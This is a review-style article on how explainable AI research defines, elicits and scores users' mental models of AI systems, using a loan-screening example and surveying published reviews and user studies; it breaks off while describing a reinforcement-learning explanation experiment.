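# Mental models of AI systems: how users' understanding is measured in explainable AI research, and why it rarely is

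## What a mental model of an AI system is

A user's mental model of an AI system is what that user believes about how the system works, what it will output and where it fails. The term comes from psychology, where researchers applied it to people's understanding of sentences, calculators and industrial plants well before machine learning became common. It now matters to explainable AI (XAI), the field that develops methods for explaining an AI system's outputs or workings, because an explanation should give people more accurate beliefs about the system. Researchers can test whether it does with a user study, in which people judge or use the explanations. The test works only if the study measures what participants believe, not just whether they like the system or perform well with it.

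In a simplified example, a bank uses an AI model to screen loan applications. The system divides an applicant's monthly debt payments by the income on the latest monthly payslip, rejects everyone whose ratio is above 40 per cent, and passes everyone else. Ines, a loan officer who works with the system, believes that it rejects people who earn less than 3,000 a month. She has also noticed that it does badly with seasonal workers, who can have a low income in one month but a comfortable income over the year. Her colleague Paul knows about the ratio and the limit, but he has never wondered which income figure the system uses, and he assumes that the rejections are sound. Both officers have a mental model of the system, and both models are partly wrong.

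### Craik and Johnson-Laird

The idea that people think with models goes back to Craik (1943), who asked in *The Nature of Explanation* how thought predicts events. He described three steps: a person translates an outside process into words, numbers or other symbols, reasons from those symbols to new ones, and translates the result back into the world, as when an engineer builds a bridge to a design. Machines can do this too. Craik's example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers that adds up oscillations of different frequencies to reproduce the water level at a given place. It looks nothing like the sea, but it is a model because it shares what he called the tide's "relation-structure", meaning that it works in the same way in the respects that matter at the moment. A creature with such a "small-scale model" of reality in its head can try out alternatives before it acts.

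On this view, a mental model can be useful without resembling the machinery. Ines's belief about income doesn't describe how the screening system computes its answer, but it will often lead her to the right forecast if the low earners who come to her branch also tend to have debts that are large relative to their pay. Craik added that any working model differs from the thing it imitates, so it is bound to break down somewhere. Since no user's model will match the system in full, it makes more sense to ask where the two differ and whether those differences affect anything important.

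Philip Johnson-Laird developed his theory of mental models more than 25 years after Craik and independently of him, according to *Reasoning about possibilities* (Johnson-Laird and Ragni, 2024). The theory began as an account of how people understand discourse by building a small model of the situation described, with a structure that matches the situation's as far as possible. Craik had thought that reasoning itself used verbal rules, but Johnson-Laird proposed that people reason with models too, drawing a conclusion by seeing what holds in all the models of the premises.

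The theory predicts certain mistakes, because quick, intuitive models represent what is true in a possibility and leave out what is false. Suppose that either Jane is kneeling by the fire and watching television, or Mark is standing at the window and looking into the garden. Told that Jane is kneeling by the fire, most people conclude that she is watching television. This doesn't follow, because the half of the sentence about Mark may be the true half, and then Jane can kneel without watching anything. Someone who reads an explanation of an AI system's output could make a similar mistake. When Paul is told that an applicant's ratio was above the limit, he pictures someone with heavy debts and doesn't consider someone whose last payslip was unusually low.

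Johnson-Laird's mental models are mostly short-lived. People build them in working memory while they read or reason. Ines, by contrast, has held her beliefs about the screening system for years. XAI researchers usually use "mental model" to mean something closer to her lasting beliefs, and that usage comes more from the study of people and machines than from Johnson-Laird's work.

### Norman's four models

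Norman's 1983 chapter *Some Observations on Mental Models* distinguishes four things that are easy to confuse. The first is the target system, t. The second is a conceptual model of that system, C(t), which designers, teachers, scientists or engineers invent to represent it accurately, consistently and completely. The third is the user's mental model, M(t), which develops through using the system and need not be technically accurate as long as it works for the user. The fourth is the scientist's conceptual model of the user's mental model, C(M(t)).

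At the bank, t is the screening system as it runs, C(t) is the developers' account of it, and M(t) is what Ines or Paul believes about it. C(M(t)) is what a researcher writes down after talking to them, since a researcher cannot observe M(t) directly. If Ines remarks that the system has it in for poor people, the researcher has to decide whether she has stated a belief about an income threshold, expressed a vague idea of the ratio, or complained. Procedures that get users to reveal their mental models, such as interviews, diagrams or prediction tasks, are called elicitation, and they all yield C(M(t)).

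To score the result, the researcher also needs a reference account, a description of the system's real behaviour to compare with the user's beliefs. For a pocket calculator, the designer's conceptual model, C(t), is enough. The developers of a large neural network may not have a conceptual model that is close to complete, in which case part of the reference account has to come from recording what the system does on many inputs.

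Norman based his remarks on watching people use technical devices, including calculators. He had reasonably experienced users think aloud while solving arithmetic problems on several types of calculator, and questioned them afterwards. They pressed CLEAR several times before each problem, even on machines that did not need clearing. One woman wrote down partial results instead of using the memory because she was not sure what the clear button would erase. Norman concluded from cases like these that mental models are incomplete and unstable, since people forget the details of a system, especially one they have not used for a while. He also concluded that people have little ability to "run" their models in their heads, mix up similar devices, keep superstitious habits, and do extra physical work to save mental work. Pressing CLEAR repeatedly is a good example of this extra work, since users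 can do it on every calculator without remembering what each one needs.

Norman offers these as general observations, not measured rates, but they matter to anyone measuring a mental model of an AI system. If models are unstable, a test given a minute after an explanation may make the explanation look more effective than it is, because the user will have forgotten some of it in a month. If models lack firm boundaries, Ines may be carrying over beliefs from the software at her last job. Norman also found that people's models include how sure they are of each part, and that people often feel unsure even of knowledge that is complete and correct, so a record of Ines's answers without her confidence in them leaves out some of what she believes.

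He also says that the parts of a mental model should correspond to things the person can observe. This helps explain Ines's mistake, because she sees incomes, debts and verdicts but is never shown a ratio.

A user can also get by without a mental model. The National Research Council report *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* distinguishes a mental model from rote sequences of actions, such as the commands people copy onto a note stuck to the screen, and from knowledge of methods for reaching a goal. A mental model is knowledge of what the system contains, how it works and why it works that way. It makes a difference when something unfamiliar comes up, because the user can try out an action mentally before choosing it and can explain why an action had the result it did.

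### Workings, outputs and failures

The definition at the head of this section has three parts because a user can be right about one and wrong about another. Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020), in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, group existing measures of mental models the same way, into users' understanding of the model, their predictions of its output and their predictions of its failures. The questions that lead people to want an explanation also cover these three parts. Those listed by Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) in *Metrics for Explainable AI* include "How does it work?", "What will it do next?" and "How do I avoid the failure modes?"

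Five applicants to the bank show how the parts separate.

| Applicant | Income on latest payslip | Monthly debt payments | Ratio | System | Ines expects | Paul expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, steady job | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% | rejects | reject | reject |
| B, steady job | 2,500 | 500 | 20% | passes | reject | pass |
| C, steady job | 6,000 | 3,000 | 50% | rejects | pass | reject |
| D, steady job | 6,000 | 1,200 | 20% | passes | pass | pass |
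| E, seasonal worker averaging 5,000 over the year | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% | rejects | reject | reject |

For applicants A and D, both officers correctly predict the system's decision, although only Paul is right about the rule, so these cases cannot show who understands how the system works. B and C can, because the officers' predictions differ. Both officers correctly predict that the system will reject E, but only Ines knows that the rejection is a mistake, because E's debts take only 20 per cent of income over the year. The form records that E works seasonally, but the system does not use this information. Ines therefore knows something about the system's error boundary, the division between the inputs on which it is right and those on which it is wrong, despite holding a false belief about how it works. Paul understands the mechanism better but would let the mistake through.

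Understanding a system in general differs from understanding one of its outputs. Hoffman and colleagues call the first global understanding and the second local understanding. Suppose Paul's manager tells Ines that the system rejected applicant C because of debt payments of 3,000 against an income of 6,000. She now more or less understands that decision, but she doesn't know whether the system limits the ratio of debt payments to income or caps debt payments at a flat amount, such as 2,500. Nor does she know where the limit lies. Many general rules could produce the same output. Users may still build a general model from a collection of individual explanations, as Mohseni and colleagues note, and explanations of single outputs are thought to overwhelm novices less. But a study that tests only whether people followed the reason for one decision does not measure their model of the system.

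### Explainable AI and its explanations

*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a literature review for the XAI programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, traces programs that explain themselves to the rule-based expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s. Those systems were meant to put their own goals and strategies into words. The agency's programme concentrated on machine learning and deep networks, whose decisions people find much harder to follow. Some researchers respond by building models simple enough to read directly. Others keep the complex model and add a separate explainer, an algorithm that describes the model's predictions from outside. There is still no standard way to define or evaluate explainability, according to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani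 and colleagues, 2025).

Most explanations that users see are one of four types. A feature-based explanation names the parts of the input that most influenced the output, which for applicant A were the low income and the debt payments. An example-based explanation shows similar cases that got the same or a similar output, such as a few earlier applicants whom the system also rejected. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, for example that A would have passed with debt payments of 800 or less. A rule-based explanation states the rule the system applied, here that it rejects applicants whose ratio of debt payments to income is above 40 per cent.

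These explanations would affect Ines's beliefs differently. The examples could easily confirm her error, because A's nearest neighbours are likely to be other low earners with heavy debts. Mohseni and colleagues report a related warning from the literature that example-based explanations can mislead when the training data are unevenly distributed. The counterfactual should make her doubt her theory, under which a change in debt would make no difference. The rule would correct her error if she believed it. None of the four would tell Paul about seasonal workers unless somebody added to the rule that the income comes from a single payslip, because they explain why the system produced an output, not when its outputs are wrong.

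All of this assumes that the explanation is true. Faithfulness, which Mohseni and colleagues call fidelity, is the degree to which an explanation describes what the system computes. It is uncertain when a separate explainer produces the explanation. For example, the bank's explainer might report a short employment history as the reason for rejecting A, although the screening system does not use employment history. This could happen if short histories and high ratios happened to go together in the cases from which the explainer built its approximation. An officer who understood and remembered this explanation would have a worse mental model than before, but would get full marks on a test of whether people understood the text. The reference account therefore has to describe the system, not the explanation.

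### Feeling that one understands

Perceived understanding is how well users say they understand the system, while tested understanding is how well they do on questions or tasks about it that have right answers. Perceived understanding can be higher or lower than tested understanding. Hoffman and colleagues point to psychological research in which people overestimate how well they understand complex causal systems, though less so once they are asked to spell out their explanation. Norman's calculator users, by contrast, doubted things they had right.

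The vocabulary of XAI evaluation makes it easy to confuse perceived understanding with actual understanding. Despite its name, explanation satisfaction is a measure of perceived understanding. Hoffman and colleagues define it as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system, and the first item on their draft scale asks people whether they understand the explanation of how it works. Paul would give high ratings on such a scale, and not knowing about the payslip would not lower them. Mohseni and colleagues list rating-scale questionnaires alongside interviews and self-explanations as ways to measure users' understanding of a model, but a questionnaire tests that understanding only if its items have right answers.

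### The chain from explanation to performance

Hoffman and colleagues set out the reasoning for why explanations should help people make better decisions. They label it a hypothesis, though much of XAI takes it for granted. In their account, initial instruction gives the user a first mental model of the task and the system, and experience, which can include the system's explanations, refines it. Good, satisfying explanations should lead to a good mental model, which in turn should lead to appropriate trust, appropriate reliance (how far users follow the system's advice in their own decisions) and better performance.

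A study can give people explanations and then measure only how many of their final decisions are correct. Suppose the bank does this with a hundred past applications. The officers decide 75 correctly without the system, and the system decides 85 correctly. Ten of its fifteen errors are rejections of seasonal workers. With the system and its explanations in front of them, two officers each score 85. The first has started to accept every output, because a decision that comes with reasons looks well considered. The second has worked out the problem with payslips and reverses all ten of those wrong rejections, but also overrules ten outputs that were right. The bank would record the same result for both officers, although only the second has learned where the system fails.

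Scores can also improve without any change in what officers believe about the system. For example, an explanation that puts debts and income side by side may help them judge the applicant directly. An unchanged score is just as hard to interpret. If the bank forbids officers to overrule a rejection, an explanation could correct all their false beliefs about the system without changing their performance. Trust ratings are no better as a guide to beliefs, since Paul's trust is high partly because of what he does not know.

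Hoffman and colleagues state as a primary hypothesis for XAI that a measure of performance also measures how good users' mental models are, but they say this is "not to be taken for granted". They cite work by Berry and Broadbent from 1984 in which people could run a simulated industrial process well with a limited and even incorrect understanding of it. They suggest examining the mental models of a representative group of 10 to 12 participants to see whether those with good models also perform well. If so, later studies might measure performance instead of examining mental models. That seems reasonable for a fixed task but riskier when the cases change, because a set of applicants who all resemble A and D would make Ines look as well informed as Paul.

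As long as nothing changes, a bank that cares about good decisions has no reason to mind how its officers reach them. But suppose the bank opens a branch in a fishing town, where half the applicants earn most of their money in the summer. The officer who accepts every output will repeat each new mistake the system makes, while the officer who knows about the payslips will at least know which rejections to check.

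## How often user studies measure mental models

To find out whether users understand a system, a researcher has to measure what they believe about it. Published figures on explainable AI (XAI) count different things, so they don't establish that almost no evaluations measure users' beliefs, even though some appear to. Some reviews count the XAI papers that include any user study. Others count the user studies that measure understanding, which may only mean that participants rated their own understanding. Neither count shows how many studies test understanding with questions that have right answers, or how many elicit a mental model.

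Suppose the bank's developers publish a paper in which they compute how closely their explainer matches the screening system. No loan officer takes part, so there is no user study. If they show the explanations to 30 officers and ask them to rate how well they understand the system from 1 to 5, they have measured perceived understanding. If they ask the officers to predict the system's decisions for ten applicants and mark the answers, they have tested understanding. If they ask Ines how she thinks the system works, they have elicited her mental model, whether or not they score it against a reference account.

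Testing overlaps with eliciting, because well-chosen applicants, such as B and C, would reveal Ines's theory about low incomes as well as produce a score.

### Papers with any user study

The largest review is *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, by Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The team worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a database of published papers and preprints, for titles and abstracts that mention explainable, interpretable, understandable or transparent AI, and found 18,254 papers. They kept the 253 whose title or abstract also contained a phrase such as "user evaluation", "human experiment" or "end-user feedback". Three people then checked whether each paper reported testing its explanation method on people. Sixteen papers were off topic. Of the other 237, 128 reported such a test, or 0.7 per cent of the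 original 18,254. Suh had expected 30 or 40 per cent, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

The finding about the 109 papers is the most reliable part of this result. Their abstracts used the language of human evaluation, but the team read the papers and found no evaluation with people. Some of the papers' authors argued that their method was explainable by design and needed no test, while others had only compared its output with labels that people had supplied. The 0.7 per cent figure is less reliable because the team did not score the remaining 18,001 papers. It counted them as having no user study because their titles and abstracts lacked the relevant words.

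The published search string looks for "human", "user" or "end-user" just before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview", but it omits "study". A paper whose abstract includes the phrase "a user study with 200 participants" would therefore count as unvalidated unless it also used one of the listed phrases.

Other reviews suggest that this matters. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong and colleagues, 2022) searched five years of nine conferences, using one group of keywords for explainable AI and another for user studies. It reviewed 97 papers, about three quarters of the number that Suh and colleagues found in all of Scopus. *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 explainable AI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found.

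Suh and colleagues anticipate part of the objection, noting that even if the real number of validated papers were ten times higher, the share would be only 7 per cent. If all 607 of Pičulin and colleagues' papers belonged among the 18,254, the share would be 3.3 per cent. So 0.7 per cent looks like a minimum, and the true share for this very wide body of papers could easily be a few per cent.

Starting from a narrower set of papers changes the share far more. The Scopus search includes any paper that contains the search terms, whatever its purpose, and Suh and colleagues accept that a refined search might leave a smaller and more relevant set. They cite three smaller reviews. Miller and colleagues looked at papers from a 2017 workshop on explainable AI, Nauta and colleagues at papers from leading AI conferences, and Wells and Bednarz at papers on reinforcement learning, in which a system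 learns by trial and error. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (Mangold, Zietz and colleagues, 2025) cites another review, by Anjomshoae and colleagues, on explainable agents and robots. A trade-press article, *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging Faces Validation Gap*, gives figures for a single medical field.

| Review | Papers it covers | Share with a user evaluation |
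|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 23 from one workshop | none |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 from Scopus | 0.7% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 300 from leading AI conferences | about 20% |
| *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging Faces Validation Gap* | 371 on cancer imaging | 28% (by experts or users) |
| Wells and Bednarz | 25 on reinforcement learning | 32% |
| Anjomshoae and colleagues | 62 on agents and robots | 59% |

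At the conferences where many researchers present new AI methods, the share of XAI papers with a user study is probably closer to Nauta and colleagues' one in five than to Suh and colleagues' one in 143. Either way, most XAI papers contain no user study and so cannot measure users' mental models.

A paper that includes a user study may still reveal little about what users believe. Of the 128 validated papers, 13 did not report how many people took part. Suh and colleagues also found that many evaluations asked participants a yes-or-no question about whether they thought the method was explainable, or had them choose between the new explanation and an obviously worse one. Most of the user studies that Pičulin and colleagues analysed did not include a comparison with a baseline or with placebic explanations, which are texts that look like explanations but carry no information about the system's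 reasons. Without such a comparison, even a good result may have nothing to do with the content of the explanation.

### What the user studies measure

Two reviews include a table showing what each study measured, with a total for each measure. For one of them, Mangold and colleagues searched the ACM and IEEE digital libraries in January 2024 for papers from 2016 to 2023. The search returned 452 results, of which 116 remained after abstract screening and 65 user studies after full-text screening. Two raters then drew up a list of concepts from the papers and marked which ones each study measured.

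The other grid appears in *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review in *Information Systems Frontiers* of 107 experiments from 2000 to 2025. Reinhard, Li and colleagues searched 20 leading journals and conferences in information systems and human-computer interaction, kept 74 of the 853 papers they found, and added 33 more by following citations. They included only experiments, so a study based on interviews alone would not qualify.

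| Measure | Mangold and colleagues (65 user studies) | Reinhard and colleagues (107 experiments) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 31 (48%) | 51 (48%) |
| Task performance | 13 (20%) | 35 (33%) |
| Perceived ease of understanding the system | 19 (29%) | no separate total |
| Understanding of the system, rated or tested | no separate total | 19 (18%) |
| Understanding of the explanation, rated or tested | no separate total | 10 (9%) |
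| Mental model | 8 (12%) | no total |

In both samples, nearly half of the studies measured trust. Fewer measured understanding, although the exact share depends on how the columns overlap. Mangold and colleagues use "understandability" to mean the perceived ease of understanding how the system functions, and they treat "mental model" as a separate concept. If all eight studies that measured a mental model also asked about ease of understanding, then 19 of the 65 studies (29 per cent) measured understanding of some kind. If none did, the total is 27 (42 per cent). The same arithmetic for Reinhard and colleagues' two columns on understanding gives 19 to 29 experiments, or 18 to 27 per cent.

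Roughly a fifth to two fifths of user studies measured understanding at all. Looser definitions of understanding would raise that share. Seven of Mangold and colleagues' studies asked about "transparency", meaning how clearly users felt they could see the link between, say, an applicant's details and the system's decision. A reviewer could reasonably count that as perceived understanding too.

Most of these measurements come from questionnaires. Of the 19 studies that measured ease of understanding, 18 used a questionnaire and one an interview. Mangold and colleagues found that the questionnaires had usually not been validated, that is, tested for whether the questions measure what they are supposed to measure.

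| What the questionnaire measured | Questionnaires | Validated |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 28 | 4, some only in part |
| Ease of understanding the system | 18 | 5 |
| Usefulness of the explanation | 17 | 1 |
| Usefulness of the system | 16 | 5 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 15 | 1 |
| Transparency | 7 | 0 |

That is 16 out of 101. Mangold and colleagues say that two other reviews found the same shortage, one by Naveed and colleagues and the other *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* by Kim, Maathuis and Sent (2024), which covers 73 studies. Without validation, two research teams can both report a score for "understandability" after asking quite different questions, so the 19 studies may not have measured the same thing even though they use the same label. Validation would make their scores easier to compare, but the scores would still measure how well people feel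 they understand.

### Studies that test understanding

Neither grid has a separate column for tests of understanding. Reinhard and colleagues' code for understanding of the system covers participants' own ratings, knowledge tests, and tasks in which people simulate the model's behaviour. The code applies to 19 experiments, so at most 18 per cent of the sample tested whether users understood the system. The real share is probably lower, because the review describes several studies of *perceived* understanding under the same heading.

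Some user studies do measure mental models. Reinhard and colleagues mention two experiments. Riefle and colleagues studied people's objective comprehension of an AI model's behaviour, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that too much information kept participants from spotting a model's errors, even when they could simulate what it would do.

Their separate code for understanding of explanations also includes some tests, in which participants recalled an explanation or answered questions about it. These shouldn't be counted as tests of understanding the system, because a participant could pass them by remembering a false explanation.

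The seven experiments that measured error detection, usually by counting how many wrong outputs participants rejected, are harder to classify. Rejecting wrong outputs may show that participants know the system's error boundary, but an officer can also reject one because she knows the applicant, without knowing where the system tends to fail. If these experiments count, and none of them is already among the 19, the maximum rises to 26 out of 107, or 24 per cent.

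Many of the 107 experiments also had no working AI system. Researchers used mock-ups, written scenarios or a hidden person acting as the system so that they could control its accuracy. If a mock-up follows a fixed rule, researchers know exactly how it works and can check participants' beliefs against that rule. But if participants read about a single invented decision, there may be no wider behaviour to check their beliefs against.

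### Studies that elicit a mental model

Of the two grids, only Mangold and colleagues' gives a direct figure for mental models, which is eight of 65 studies. They define a mental model as the user's conceptual understanding of how the system functions, including its purpose. Their example is a study in which users had to explain their understanding of the algorithms, which is elicitation in the sense used here. They included a concept in the grid only if it occurred in at least five papers, so the grid could not have shown a total between one and four.

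The figure could easily be too low. The definition covers how a system works but leaves out beliefs about what it will output and where it fails. Perceived error rate, predictability, and users' estimates of the AI's confidence might have captured those beliefs, but each appeared in only one study, and Mangold and colleagues excluded concepts measured in fewer than five papers. The raters also looked only at the final evaluation in each paper. If the bank's developers had interviewed Ines about her beliefs while testing an early prototype and given everyone a trust questionnaire at the end, their paper would be counted as measuring trust but not mental models.

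The count of eight studies could also be too high for some purposes. The grid does not record how the studies elicited people's beliefs, or whether the researchers compared those beliefs with a reference account. A study that collected users' theories about an algorithm and sorted them into themes would count the same as one that scored each theory for accuracy.

In Reinhard and colleagues' coding scheme, the accuracy of mental models is one of four minor items under "Others", beside curiosity, second chances and social competence, and has no column in the grid. Yet the 107 papers in the sample include at least one study of mental models, Anderson and colleagues' *Mental models of mere mortals with explanations of reinforcement learning*. Neither grid, then, gives a reliable count of studies that elicited a mental model.

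### Why the reviews cannot simply be added together

Pooling the reviews would be the obvious remedy for their small samples. Rong and colleagues reviewed 97 papers. *User-Centered Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, by Al-Ansari, Al-Thani and Al-Mansoori, covers 101 studies with human subjects, and *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues, covers 82 healthcare studies. With the three reviews by Mangold, Reinhard and Kim and their colleagues, the six samples total 525.

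The 525 studies include duplicates, so a pooled total would count some of them two or three times. An experiment by Dodge and colleagues on how explanations affect judgements of fairness appears in both Mangold and colleagues' sample and Reinhard and colleagues', as does one by Guesmi and colleagues on how much detail to give when explaining recommendations. Rong and colleagues drew on CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, over some of the same years as Reinhard and colleagues, so their samples may also overlap. A healthcare study could appear in any of the general reviews.

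The selection criteria also favour some measures over others. Mangold and colleagues included only papers whose text contained "trust", "engagement" or "cognitive load". This may have excluded few papers, because so many XAI papers mention trust, but any effect would have raised the share of studies measuring trust and lowered the share measuring mental models. Reinhard and colleagues included only experiments, which works against mental models more directly because it excludes studies that rely only on long interviews, where people describe in their own words how they think a system works.

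Reviews also sort measures into different categories. Reinhard and colleagues describe Rong and colleagues' review as organised around trust and usability. According to Mangold and colleagues, Kim and colleagues separate the quality of an explanation from what it contributes to the user's experience. Reviews can treat even one simple measure differently. Suppose the bank asks its officers to rate how predictable they find the screening system. Mangold and colleagues found predictability in a single study and dropped it. Reinhard and colleagues list it under "utility", with ease of use and satisfaction. Another reviewer might well count it as perceived understanding.

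### What range the evidence allows

The best available estimate is that 12 per cent of user studies elicited mental models, but it is weak. The 65 studies behind it were not a random sample of XAI user studies, and even a random sample of that size would leave the true share anywhere between about 6 and 22 per cent. In the other grid, at most 18 per cent of Reinhard and colleagues' experiments tested people's understanding of the system, which suggests a similar upper end if prediction tests count as eliciting mental models. A range of roughly 5 to 20 per cent seems defensible. The share that scored the elicited models against the system's real behaviour may be a good deal smaller.

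The share is smaller among all XAI papers. If one paper in five has a user study and 12 per cent of those studies elicit a mental model, then about one XAI paper in 40 elicits one. If only 0.7 per cent of papers have a user study, which is Suh and colleagues' figure, the share is less than one in a thousand. "Almost none" is therefore a fair description of XAI papers as a whole, but an overstatement for user studies, where the share may be nearer one in eight.

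These estimates also describe an older kind of system. The studies Mangold and colleagues reviewed stop in 2023, and Reinhard and colleagues found that experiments up to 2025 were mostly about recommenders and decision-support systems, with very little on generative AI or AI agents. Neither review gives a separate figure for how often researchers ask people what they believe about a chatbot.

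## Interviews, diagrams and written accounts

The most direct way to find out what Ines believes about the screening system is to ask her. She could answer questions, talk while she works, write her own explanation or draw a diagram. To score her account, a researcher has to compare it with what the system does, and the result depends on choices that are easy to overlook when looking only at the score.

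### Ways of asking

Hoffman and colleagues list eleven methods for eliciting mental models, drawn from fields such as cognitive psychology and instructional design. In one, the prediction task, users say what the system will do. Most of the others ask people to express or recognise their own understanding.

| Method | What Ines would do | Strength | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think-aloud | Say what she is thinking as she reviews applications | Rich detail | Slow to transcribe and analyse |
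| Think-aloud with questions | Do the same while a researcher asks about particular points | Follows up a point as it arises | Depends on the interviewer's skill |
| Structured interview | Answer prepared questions about the system | Covers the parts the researcher chooses | Depends on the questions and the interviewer |
| Retrospection, self-explanation or teach-back | Go back over a decision, or explain the system in her own words | Rich detail, and explaining helps people learn | Slow to analyse, and people overrate their understanding |
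| Card sorting | Group cards such as "income" and "debt" by how closely they are related | Shows which concepts she connects | Reveals little about processes |
| Diagram or concept map | Draw the concepts and label the links between them | Thorough, and allows any kind of link | Takes time to draw |
| Nearest neighbour | Pick the explanation or diagram closest to her own view | Quick | People overrate their understanding |
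| Glitch detection | Find the mistakes in a flawed explanation | Can expose oversimplified beliefs | Someone has to plant the mistakes |
| ShadowBox Lite | List what is good and bad about an explanation, then see an expert's list | Quick | May miss much of the model |

The method affects which of Ines's beliefs the researcher discovers. In a card sort, she might put "income" next to "rejection", but so might Paul, because the ratio also depends on income. A diagram would distinguish them, because Ines would draw an arrow to the verdict from income but not from debt, while Paul would draw arrows from both. Seasonal workers probably wouldn't come up in either task unless the researcher had thought to include them, but Ines might well mention them in an interview.

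Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one method, partly because the results can disagree. They cite a study by St.-Cyr and Burns in which people who drew better diagrams of a system did not predict its behaviour any better. They also want a quick method that produces easily scored data, and suggest giving people a few prompts straight after a task, such as to describe the main steps in the algorithm or say when it might go wrong. *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) still sets out the methods by their strengths and weaknesses and leaves the choice to the researcher.

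### Turning an account into a score

Suppose the bank asks both officers to explain the screening system. Ines says, "It turns down anyone on less than 3,000 a month. You have to be careful with seasonal workers, because one bad month gets them turned down even if the year was fine." Paul says, "It rejects everyone whose debt payments are over 40 per cent of their income. The people it rejects can't afford the loan."

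The researcher writes the reference account and splits it into single claims. She then compares each officer's statements with the account and marks each claim as correct, wrong or missing in the officer's version.

| Proposition | Ines | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| The system uses income | correct | correct |
| It uses debt payments | missing | correct |
| It divides debt payments by income | missing | correct |
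| It rejects anyone whose ratio is above 40 per cent | wrong | correct |
| It takes income from the latest payslip alone | missing | missing |
| It wrongly rejects some seasonal workers | correct | wrong |

There are several ways to score these accounts. Ines got two of the six propositions right, so her account is 33 per cent complete. Paul got four right, so his is 67 per cent complete. Counting only the propositions each of them addressed, Ines got two out of three right and Paul four out of five. Subtracting wrong answers from correct ones gives Ines a score of 1 and Paul a score of 3.

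Accuracy and completeness are easy to confuse. Hoffman and colleagues break an expert's explanation of cruise control into ten concepts, seven relations and six propositions. To gauge how complete a user's mental model is, they suggest calculating the percentage of concepts, relations and propositions in the user's explanation that also appear in the expert's. Read literally, this measures accuracy, and a user who made a single true statement would score 100 per cent. To measure completeness, the researcher has to divide by the number of propositions in the expert's explanation.

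How the researcher splits the reference account matters even more. The first four propositions in the table could easily be merged into "It rejects anyone whose debt payments are above 40 per cent of income." Ines would get that wrong and Paul would get it right. Each officer would then have one proposition correct, one wrong and one missing, and Paul's lead would disappear, although neither account had changed. A researcher who cares about the error boundary should score it separately, or decide on its weight before reading any accounts.

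A second person should code at least some of the accounts, because people read them differently. Ines said that "one bad month sinks" a seasonal worker. The first coder took this as a remark about seasonal workers and marked the payslip proposition as missing. A second coder might reasonably conclude that Ines knows the system looks at only one month, and mark the proposition as correct. If they agree on everything else, they agree on five of the six propositions, or 83 per cent.

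Many studies of this kind use the Jaccard index instead, which divides the number of codes that both coders applied by the number that either applied. The first coder applied three codes to Ines's account and the second applied the same three plus one more, so the index is 75 per cent. It is lower because it doesn't count the two propositions that both coders left blank as agreement. High agreement means that the coders apply the scheme in the same way, but they could still both be working from a bad reference account.

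### Sound explanations and complete ones

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, scored accounts this way to find out what kind of explanation gives people the best mental model. They distinguished an explanation's soundness, or how truthfully each part describes the system, from its completeness, or how much of the system it describes. Soundness is close to faithfulness as defined earlier.

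Their music recommender found 15 Last.fm listeners with tastes similar to the participant's, took artists from their listening histories, and chose songs with 100 decision trees. Seventeen people with no background in computer science listened to up to eight recommended songs each, with explanations on paper in front of them. After each song, a researcher asked why they thought the system had recommended it.

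One of the four groups of participants got explanations that were high in both soundness and completeness, one got explanations that were medium in both, and the other two got explanations that were high in one and low in the other. The soundest sheets showed a sample of the real decision trees, while the least sound showed a stand-in that used a single feature, such as loudness. To make explanations less complete, the team left out information such as the flow chart of the whole process and showed fewer similar listeners.

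Two researchers independently coded two complete transcripts, 12 per cent of the data, and reached 83 per cent agreement on the Jaccard index. One of them then coded the rest. Each participant's score was the number of correct statements minus the number of incorrect ones, converted to a scale from 0 to 10.

Three of the four highest scores came from the group whose explanations were both sound and complete. Participants given sound but incomplete explanations had some of the worst mental models. Those in the two high-completeness groups named an average of 5.5 features that the system used and 4.6 that it did not. The averages in the other groups were 4.3 and 6.3. Nobody scored above 8.4, and every participant at some point assumed the system had information it lacked, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though everyone had a full list of its inputs.

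Kulesza and colleagues conclude that completeness matters more than soundness. Each group had only four or five people, so one or two unusually attentive participants could have produced much of the pattern, and the team describes the study as qualitative. The scoring also gave remarks made during the session the same weight as answers to the final questionnaire. Participants could consult the explanation sheets while they spoke, so some of their correct statements may reflect what they could read at the time rather than what they would remember.

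In their coding scheme, the researchers marked it as an error to say that the system followed a single path through a decision tree, although some participants had seen an explanation with only one tree. This was clearly right, because the researchers were scoring beliefs about the system rather than about the explanation.

### Explaining an agent that plays a game

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, ran a larger experiment with 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom had taken an AI course. The participants watched an AI agent control a tank in a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to attack one object on the map, and participants guessed which one before seeing its choice.

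One group saw no explanations. A second saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game that most affected the agent's calculations. A third saw reward bars, which show the gains and losses the agent expected from each possible action. The fourth saw both maps and bars. At the end, everyone described in writing the steps in the agent's approach.

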